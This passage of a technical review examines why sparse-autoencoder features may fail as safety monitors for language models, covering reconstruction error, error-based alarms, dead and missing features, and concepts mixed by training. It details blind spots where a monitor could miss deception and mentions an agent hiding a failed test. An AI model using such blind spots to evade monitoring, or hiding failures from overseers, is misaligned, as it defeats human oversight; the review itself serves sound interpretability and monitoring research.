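The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error vector, and less for SAEs that were wider or had more active features. It did more than correct for the SAE shrinking every activation. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but if $B$ only scaled them back up, $Bx$ would point the same way as $x$, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

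According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that this figure comes from a score averaged over coordinates, which need not equal the predictable share of the whole error. Suppose one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9, of which the map explains 10 percent, and another has a variance of 1, of which it explains 90 percent. The average score is 50 percent, but the map explains only 1.8 of the 10 units of total variance, or 18 percent.

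### What changes as the dictionary grows

To see which part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider, Engels and colleagues computed the fraction of variance left unexplained after adding $Bx$ to the SAE's reconstruction. In the middle layers they studied most closely, this nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as width grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Almost all the improvement from a wider dictionary therefore came from reducing the linear error, as expected if that error contains features not yet learned. At other layers the nonlinear share fell somewhat with width, though this result is based on few SAEs. Allowing more active features also reduced the nonlinear share.

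For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve for the total FVU is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$. By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves 31 percent of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves 22 percent, and the unexplained share stays above 18.6 percent at any width. That floor is higher than the flat line for nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would also remain, and under their model this would be dense structure.

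The floor is an extrapolation, and training can affect it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that wider dictionaries need more varied activations before their scores stop improving. The scores of a dictionary with 128,000 features were still improving between 640 million and 1.28 billion training tokens. If the widest SAEs in a collection were trained on too little varied data, a curve fitted to them flattens too early. A concept's presence in the error also doesn't prove that it lacks a simple direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an optimal dictionary can leave out an ordinary feature, for instance when that feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are off.

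Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs at layer 20 to test to what extent larger SAEs fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted most of the variation in the larger SAE's error. On a sample of 100 tokens, the per-token linear error shrank as SAE width increased, while the per-token nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

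### How different the two parts are

If the nonlinear error consisted only of mistakes introduced by the SAE, a new SAE trained on it should find little to learn. Engels and his co-authors trained one SAE on each part of the error from a 16,000-feature dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part explained 41 percent of the variance, against 46 percent for the linear part, and automated labels for its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. Since an SAE could still explain 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear part, that part evidently contains some sparse structure.

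Superposition gives one reason to expect this. In the earlier example of three concept directions 120 degrees apart, suppose the concepts' strengths vary independently with equal variance, and the dictionary lacks only the third concept. The error is then the third concept's contribution, but the best linear map predicts only two-thirds of its variance because the other two concepts interfere. The remaining one-third of the variance counts as nonlinear error, although it comes from an ordinary missing feature.

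Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, removed some features from the dictionary and added controlled amounts of noise. Noise in the activations correlated at 0.98 with the estimate of dense structure, and noise in the output correlated at 0.90 with the estimate of introduced error. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on how real features are arranged. It also counts noise in the activations as linear error, so a predictable error does not necessarily consist of concepts.

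Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model, so a monitor can't safely ignore the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction at layer 20, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored, with perhaps slightly more recovery from the linear error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the decomposition on SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Google's general-purpose ones. Their remaining error was less predictable by a linear map, and its nonlinear share was higher. This fits the view that much of the linear error comes from features the SAE has not learned, since a dictionary that can use its whole width for medicine learns more medical features. It also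 shows that the nonlinear share can differ between SAEs at the same layer. But the medical SAEs had an advantage because they were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, and both studies used Gemma 2 rather than the newer Gemma 3.

### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

Some of the error might come from the encoder, which has to choose features and their strengths in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and the number of active features the same but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that adds features one at a time to fit the activation. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear share hardly changed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that better inference with a frozen SAE decoder gave modest gains on synthetic data. The same procedure did much better with the true directions, because the learned directions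 were wrong.

Features from earlier in the network helped a little more. The SAE outputs of components that feed into layer 20 predicted between 4 and 14 percent of its nonlinear error, and at most about 10 percent of its total error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the error is calculated from that reconstruction.

Reducing the error may also be the wrong goal. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts a linearly predictable component from the activations before training the SAEs. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model's predictions degraded less when reconstructions replaced its activations at several layers at once.

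### From missing information to missed behaviour

Persistent error shows that the SAE leaves information out, but not that this information concerns deception or harmful intent. The missing part could just as well encode position in the text or small differences in topic, and the loss measurements above come from ordinary text.

Testing the link between reconstruction error and missed behaviour would require labelled examples of the behaviour, matched with text on similar subjects where it doesn't occur. A linear probe that detects the behaviour from the error alone would be weak evidence that the SAE missed it. The linear part of the error is $Bx$, and if $B$ is invertible, a probe can read from $Bx$ anything that it could read from $x$, including concepts that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. Stronger evidence would be a classifier that detects the behaviour from the activation when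 an equally well-trained one cannot detect it from the SAE's code.

Researchers could then test whether the model uses the missing part by combining the reconstruction from an honest answer with the error from a matched deceptive one and letting the model continue. If this makes it lie more often, the error contained something that contributes to lying. Without such evidence, the decomposition is only a reason to doubt premise 1 for any given behaviour.

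### Error size as an alarm

A team can compute the reconstruction error on every token without labels, so it might serve as a warning that the monitor is unreliable. An SAE learns its directions and thresholds from a particular sample of activations. Input unlike that sample may produce components that no feature covers, which the SAE must either omit or approximate with features that fit poorly.

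Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, turned this into a gate for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written labels. Their system tries to improve CLIP's accuracy by amplifying an image's active SAE features. It adds the following to the activation $x$:

$$c\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + c\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The first term moves the image away from the average image and so exaggerates whatever is distinctive about it. The second injects the reconstruction error, with a length of $c\sqrt{\text{FVU}(x)}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert$. Here $\text{FVU}(x)$ is the score for one image, its squared error divided by its squared distance from the mean. A high score means that the adjustment is contaminated, so above a threshold the system skips it and falls back on plain CLIP. The threshold is a percentile of the scores on unlabelled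 training images.

The table shows accuracy with one SAE trained on three image collections, including CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, and a threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Images | Plain CLIP | Always adjusted | With FVU gate | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
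| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

On Aircraft and SUN, which the SAE was not trained on, the gate prevented a loss of about six points. On Caltech101, it blocked adjustments that would have helped. The SAE was trained on bird images but still reconstructed them less accurately than predicting the mean would have, with an average FVU of 1.93, so high error is not a reliable sign of novelty.

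The gate failed in the opposite way on EuroSAT, passing most of the satellite images even though they were new to the SAE. A stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, still passed 54 percent of them, and accuracy fell to 30.4 percent, lower than with no gate. Low reconstruction error did not mean that the features were useful for the task.

A language monitor could use the same gate by treating a high-error token as unread and sending the passage to another detector or a person. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose a score for language models that combines the error with the features that fire:

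$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x) \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error in training, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it fires. Rare features raise the score sharply. A feature that fires on one in a thousand examples adds 6.9 times its strength, while one that fires on half of them adds nothing.

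In a small model trained on children's stories without spelling mistakes, putting a typo in every word made nearly 30 percent more distinct features fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5 percent of words also made more features fire, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. Suresh and colleagues report that successful jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, also register as unfamiliar. An alarm that responds to both jailbreaks and typos can be used to flag text for review, but not to identify the threat.

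For image-and-text models, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that reconstruction error separates attacks from safe inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random safe input) of about 0.999. The result concerns reconstruction error in general rather than SAE features. The attacks and safe inputs also came from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed to the separation.

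Any such alarm needs a sensible baseline. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the squared error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, because a few tokens have activation norms ten to a hundred times larger than the rest. A threshold on raw error would mostly flag those tokens. Dividing the error by each token's distance from the mean, as the FVU gate does, reduces this problem. But the persistence that Engels and colleagues found suggests that some ordinary contexts would still trigger the alarm repeatedly.

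### Why low error is not a clearance

A low FVU can hide the loss of a small component, as in the example of the intention to mislead, but the gate also passes larger errors. On CIFAR-100, every image passed even though the average FVU was 0.21. Error length grows with the square root of FVU, so this average corresponds to an error nearly half as long as the activation's distance from the mean.

A few dominant directions can make the score look better still. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the single direction of greatest variance from everything else. If that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, then

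$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the rest unexplained.

The direction with the most variance may have little effect on the model. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE used 593 features for a direction that had no functional effect after the first token. They also describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which a component with only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector carried most of the vector's effect. Swapping that component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped instead. The experiment used proprietary models, has no known replication and didn't test whether SAEs preserve the component.

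*ScopeSAE* (2026) found that SAE error was almost perpendicular to the direction to which the model's prediction is most sensitive, with an average cosine of 0.01. The part of the error along that direction therefore made up only about a ten-thousandth of its squared length, yet restoring that part alone lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.111. A threshold on total error could not detect whether such a small component was present.

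Per-prompt reconstruction error can also fail to track errors in predicted behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B to test how well the effects of individual features predict their combined effect. Across three simple language tasks, FVU correlated at only −0.01 to −0.11 with errors in the sign of the predicted effect, so the predicted signs were no more reliable on prompts with low reconstruction error.

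## Dead features and concepts the dictionary never learned

Even if the feature activations together keep the relevant information, a single-feature alarm needs one feature that carries it (premise 2). Papers on SAEs commonly report the share of dead features, which never fire on a stated sample of text. A low share is weak evidence for this premise, because a dictionary can have no dead features and still lack a feature for the behaviour.

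### Dead, rare and missing

A dead feature takes up a place in the dictionary and does nothing. Nobody is likely to build an alarm on one by accident, because there are no passages from which to label it. But dead features reduce the dictionary's capacity. If 70 percent of a dictionary's 32,000 features are dead, only 9,600 are left to represent concepts.

A working feature that fires rarely can look dead in a small sample. If a feature fires on one token in a million, the chance that it never fires in a sample of $N$ tokens is about $e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}$. That is 90 percent for 100,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent for 10 million. The chance is higher in real samples, because a feature for an unusual subject may fire fifty times in one document and nowhere else.

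Papers define dead features differently, and the difference matters for safety monitoring. Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples, and they checked that the share of dead features levels off at about that sample size. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, count any feature that fires on fewer than one token in a million. A deception feature that fires once in half a million tokens would usually be dead under the first definition but not the second. A team that deletes "dead" features to save memory could therefore delete a working deception detector, and the average loss would hardly change, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's pruning test showed.

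A missing concept is something the model represents but the dictionary has no feature for. Dead features waste capacity and rare ones are hard to find, but a missing concept can't be detected by an alarm that relies on a single feature. Counting features won't show that a concept is missing, because every feature may be in use for something else. A trained classifier might still recover the concept from several broader features, but the concept won't appear in any feature's label.

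### Why features die

A feature that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no gradient to adjust its encoder weights. Simon and colleagues asked why the same SAE design left almost no dead features on GPT-2 but left 72 percent of features dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. They found that most of these features are dead before training starts. (An appendix gives 98 percent dead after training for AlphaFold3, presumably with different settings.)

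The encoder's raw measurement for a feature, before the activation rule applies, is its pre-activation $z_i$. The offsets start at zero, so at the outset $z_i$ is just the product of the feature's encoder weights $w_i$ with the activation $x$. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation over all tokens. Then

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal from the input}}$$

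The shift is the same for every token. In the paper's illustration, one entry of the activation is always close to 1,000, while the others vary with the text, by about 1 around zero. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large entry starts at −10 on every token, and hardly any input can lift it above zero. If the weight is +0.01, the feature starts at +10 and fires on everything. Only features whose weight on that entry is almost exactly zero respond to the text.

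The severity of the problem depends on the size of the mean relative to the size of the variation:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. The death rate follows in a few steps. Before training, each $w_i$ is a random direction of length one. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of different features then follow a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, and the signal of any one feature varies from token to token with standard deviation $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Among $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is about 4.26. A feature is dead if even this largest signal cannot cancel its negative shift, which happens when the shift lies below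 $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts removes $d$ altogether:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right)$$

ReLU sets negative measurements to zero. This rate cannot exceed 50 percent, however large $\gamma$ becomes, because half of all random directions point towards the mean.

In a TopK SAE, a feature must also rank among the $k$ strongest of all $n$ features on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the features with the largest shifts win nearly every time, and the share that never wins is approximately

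$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

This share includes the features that never rise above zero. With 8,192 features and a budget of 64, $t_k$ is 2.42, which gives these rates for an untrained SAE:

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 4.26 | 16% | 92% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

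The TopK approximation is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3 percent is rough.

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with the initial death rates at 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Where activations have heavy tails, the formula predicts too many deaths, because an occasional extreme token activates features that ordinary tokens could not. For this reason, some layers of the protein model ESM3 had 5 to 15 percent fewer features dead by ReLU than predicted.

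They trained an SAE with no dead features for every language model in their suite. That is encouraging for language monitors, but the models were GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT, all small by current standards. The mechanism also affects language models. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55 percent of features were dead before training. Since the share of dead features varies so much by layer, a developer has to check the layer that the monitor will use. Calculating $\gamma$ takes little compute and can be done before training anything.

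### Reviving dead features

Some dead features recover during ordinary training. In synthetic tests with $\gamma = 20$, features that TopK had excluded recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant features reduced their own measurements and let other features into the top K. Features stuck below zero can recover only when the SAE's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ learns the mean, because the encoder subtracts this offset from every activation, and this takes much longer. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after two million steps.

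Developers usually add an auxiliary loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. But this loss also sets negative measurements to zero first, so a feature stuck below zero gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that the loss instead helps by keeping up some borderline features that would otherwise sink below zero while the dominant features shrink. This works when $\gamma$ is moderate and fails when it is high. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75 percent of features were dead without the auxiliary loss and about 25 percent with it.

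An older remedy, resampling, periodically replaces the weights of dead features with directions suited to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Another, ghost gradients, sends dead features an artificial training signal. In Simon and colleagues' comparisons, ghost gradients helped somewhat on some models but did not fix feature death caused by a large mean.

Mean-centring removes the constant shift in the activations that causes dead features. The developer sets $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of the activations before training. This reduced the initial share of dead features from 83 percent to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3.

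The number of dead features depends on which centre is subtracted from the activations. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the mean away from typical tokens, and centring on it raised the share of dead features from 55 to 89 percent. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced that share to zero. Centring cannot help much when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions carried 99 percent of the variance, and 73 percent of features were dead at initialization even after centring. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally solved this problem.

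A developer who only minimizes the share of dead features can also end up with a poor SAE. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features, but more than 640 features were active at once instead of the intended 64.

### Live features and missing concepts

Simon and colleagues also measured directly how many of 187 known biological concepts SAEs captured at layer 24 of ESM3, a protein model. They counted a concept as captured if some feature detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. With 8,192 features, the ordinary SAE captured 73 concepts and the centred one 127. A centred SAE with only 2,048 features captured 100, so reviving features increased coverage more than quadrupling the dictionary did.

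Sixty of the 187 concepts, about a third, still had no such feature in the best SAE, even though centring had eliminated almost all dead features at that layer. The list was also favourable, because it included only the 187 of 833 concepts that had already shown at least moderate scores in an earlier protein model.

Anthropic's early work on a large language model found that dictionaries were more likely to have features for concepts that appeared often in the training text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2, 35 and 65 percent of the features were dead, leaving some 12 million live ones in the largest dictionary. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. Across groups of concepts such as chemical elements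 and cities, a concept had roughly an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was close to one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The evidence for the rule comes from names of things, and nobody knows whether it holds for conduct such as deception, which has no fixed vocabulary. But the training incentive behind it applies to any concept. When a dictionary has room for only some concepts, training favours the features that remove the most error on average. A feature removes roughly $p\alpha^2$ per token, where $p$ is the share of tokens on which its concept occurs and $\alpha$ is the concept's strength. A feature for a topic with strength 3 on one token in a thousand reduces error by about 0.009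 per token. A feature for a stronger but rarer concept, such as a deceptive intention with strength 10 on one token in ten million, reduces it by about 0.00001, which is 900 times less.

The remedies for dead features may make this worse. Simon and colleagues' training code treats a feature as dead after 256,000 examples without firing. A feature that correctly fires on one token in ten million would count as dead about 97 percent of the time. The auxiliary loss would then train it on common errors, which could turn a correct but rare feature into a more frequent one. No published test cited here measures how often that happens, but a developer who wants rare features should probably use a much longer waiting period.

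### Random dictionaries as a control

Counting the concepts a dictionary misses requires a full list of concepts, which researchers have for synthetic activations but not for a real language model. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 known concept directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a budget of 20 active ones, and counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

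When all concepts were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and JumpReLU SAEs also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the fixed limit on active features per token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

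In a second version of the test, concept frequency ranged from one in 16 samples to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the others 7 to 9 percent, and the concepts they recovered were almost all frequent ones. This result is more relevant to safety monitors than the first because it matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet and concerns the concepts a monitor most needs.

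A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions, because a large set of directions offers many ways to build the same vector. To test this on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed random throughout training, drawn to match the overall covariance of the activations. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third version, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

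The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with 73,728 features and a budget of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most predictive feature for a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing would score 50 percent. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country the model places Paris in, without altering others.

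| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

In these SAEs, 0.1 percent of features were dead in the fully trained version, 0.5 percent with a random decoder and 1 percent with a random encoder. A dictionary whose features respond to random directions therefore scores almost as well on the dead-feature test as a properly trained one.

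The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can move a long way towards a concept.

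A monitor uses the encoder's output, so the random encoder is the most relevant control. Its best feature reached 64 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the trained SAE, so training produced features that follow concepts more closely. But 14 of the 22 points above guessing came from using labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728 random measurements. Someone who searches a large dictionary for a "deception" feature and finds one that separates a few dozen examples should expect part of that success to be chance. Searching a random encoder of the same width in the same way would measure how much of it is.

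### The wrong active budget

The missing concept may also appear in the dictionary only as part of a feature that mixes several concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this happens when the number of features allowed to be active at once is smaller than the number of concepts present.

Suppose flattery and deceit are two perpendicular directions, $a$ and $b$, each with strength 1 when present. Both occur together on 60 percent of tokens, and each occurs alone on 20 percent. The SAE can use only one feature per token. A correct dictionary, with one feature for $a$ and one for $b$, has to leave out one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.6. If the mixed direction $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the deceit feature, the dictionary reconstructs flattery alone and the combination perfectly. Its squared error is 0.5 on deceit alone,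 for an average of 0.1. Training reduces this error, so it will lead to the second dictionary. The reading along the mixed direction is 0.71 for both flattery alone and deceit alone, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same in trained SAEs. They generated data from 50 perpendicular concepts, with 11 present on average. With a budget of 11 active features, the SAE learned the correct features. With a budget of 5, it learned mixtures of concepts and reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same budget had an error of 4.88. In a smaller test, they started the SAE at the correct solution and set the budget to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. They also proved that, below the true budget, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so a better optimizer would not help. Too large a budget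 also produced mixtures, though many features stayed correct.

When training began with a budget of 2 and raised it to the correct 11, many features were still wrong at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering the budget produced the correct features.

Negative mixtures may be the most harmful kind for an alarm. When two concepts seldom occur together, each feature tends to pick up a negative component of the other concept. If deceit is rare in the legal text on which the SAE was trained, its deceit feature might point along $b - 0.5a$, where $b$ stands for deceit and $a$ now stands for legal language. With that direction scaled to length one, deceit in casual conversation scores 0.89, but equally strong deceit in a contract scores only 0.45, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.6 would miss it.

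In real models the evidence is indirect, since nobody has the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, varying the budget of active features. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of feature directions, which should be higher when features mix in the same concepts. It rose sharply as the budget fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few features did best at about the same budget. For Gemma the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, so it can rule out budgets that are much too low but cannot identify the best one. Many open SAEs use fewer than 100 active features. If the result holds for them, their features are more mixed than they need to be, and this mixing partly explains their good reconstruction scores at such small budgets.

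### How far synthetic results carry over

Synthetic tests are supposed to be the easy case for SAEs, which rest on the linear representation hypothesis. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a design that fails on data built to satisfy this hypothesis has little hope on a real model.

That reasoning requires the synthetic data to be easier in every respect, and crowding is one respect in which they may not be. When an SAE measures a concept of strength 1, the other active concepts add interference, with a standard deviation of about

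$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{concepts active at once}}{\text{dimensions}}}$$

if their directions are random and their strengths similar. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, this is 0.45. If Gemma 2 2B had 160 active concepts in its 2,304 dimensions, it would be 0.26. The true number for Gemma is unknown, but the synthetic test could easily be harder than the real task in this respect. Korznikov and colleagues' remark that a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty is therefore doubtful.

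SynthSAEBench is less crowded and closer to language in its structure. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once and an interference of about 0.21. Some concepts occur far more often than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies, where a specific concept can be present only if its general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, so at least 12,288 concepts cannot have their own feature, even if none of the features are dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they think a real model always has more concepts than its SAE has features.

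The best SAE features detected their closest concepts with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most frequent concepts. A linear method could therefore recover the information from the activations, so the shortfall came from the SAEs. Unlike the SAEs, however, the probes were trained with labels.

In both this benchmark and real language models, Matryoshka SAEs have better features but worse reconstruction than their rivals, and probes beat individual features. This agreement is a reason to trust the benchmark for ranking designs. The TopK results, however, show the risk of relying on any single synthetic test. TopK recovered almost every concept in Korznikov and colleagues' simplest setting, but on Gemma the gap between its trained and randomized versions was about as small as for the other designs. They conclude that its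 success was an artefact of the set-up.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that nobody knows the right number of concepts, the right correlations or the right depth of hierarchy for a real model, and that some concepts may not be directions at all. Their synthetic tests show that an SAE can reconstruct well, keep its features alive and still lack most of the concepts. The tests don't establish what share of concepts a real model's dictionary misses, so they don't support the claim that such a dictionary has found only one concept in a thousand.

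### What the training text contains

How often a concept occurs depends on the SAE's training text, which developers can change. The real-model SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues and of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso were trained on web text and similar material, while a safety monitor would run on conversations and the transcripts of AI agents. If a behaviour occurs on one token in ten million, a training run of 500 million tokens contains about 50 examples. If it never occurs, nothing in training favours a feature for it. The SAE may still learn a related feature, since web text is full of stories about liars, but that feature will help only if the model represents its own deception in a similar way.

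Refusal is a good test of whether a dictionary has missed a concept, because researchers know the direction in advance. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The model therefore uses this direction, and a dictionary should be able to express it.

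Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few SAE features in a small Qwen chat model. SAEs trained on chat conversations did this more accurately than SAEs trained on the Pile, which did it poorly, and their features were easier to interpret. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the SAEs' training text. This is direct evidence that a standard dictionary can lack a compact representation of safety-relevant behaviour that the model plainly has. Changing the training text may be a harder fix for deception than for refusal, because refusals are common in chat logs and easy to recognize.

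Another approach is to train SAEs on text the model generates itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that training on text unlike anything the model has learned produces features that reflect the dataset rather than the model. They had each model generate about 100 million tokens from an empty prompt and trained SAEs on the result. To measure reliability, they trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, paired the features one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

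For Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent of features were shared when using the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22 percent for three collections of instructions and answers, a format Pythia had not been trained to follow. The model's own text had no advantage over ordinary web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9 percent with the model's own text, 9 percent with the web collection FineWeb and 11 percent with the Pile.

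About nine in ten features of a Llama dictionary had no close counterpart in a second dictionary trained on the same data. The training runs were short, at 150 million tokens, and longer runs might produce more similar dictionaries. Still, a team that finds a convincing deception feature in one dictionary cannot assume that retraining will produce it again. If the team finds no such feature, retraining from a different random initialization might produce one.

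Text generated from an empty prompt is also a poor source of rare behaviour. About 6.6 percent of the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary never appeared in its sample of 121 million tokens. Conduct that requires a particular situation, such as an agent with a reason to hide a failed test, would be rarer still. Cho and colleagues' SAEs did better than SAEs trained on web text on ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of reviews and the topic of news articles, but these results are little evidence of how well the SAEs capture rare conduct.

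Another option is to train a dictionary for a single domain, as O'Neill and colleagues did for medicine. A safety team could include agent transcripts chosen because they are likely to contain problems. If these made up one percent of the training text and the behaviour occurred on one in a hundred of their tokens, its overall frequency would be one in 10,000 instead of one in ten million. If Anthropic's rule of thumb applied, the dictionary would then need about 10,000 live features, rather than ten million, to have an even chance of containing one dedicated to the behaviour.

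As with any wide dictionary, the team would need many varied transcripts. These would not need labels, but they would have to include real misbehaviour by the model. Most available examples of deception are staged, with an instruction to lie or an invented scenario, and the easiest feature for an SAE to learn from them may be one for the staging rather than the deception.

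## Dense features that fire on much of the text

Some features fire on 10 to 50 percent of all tokens, often in passages with nothing obvious in common. Researchers usually call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens.

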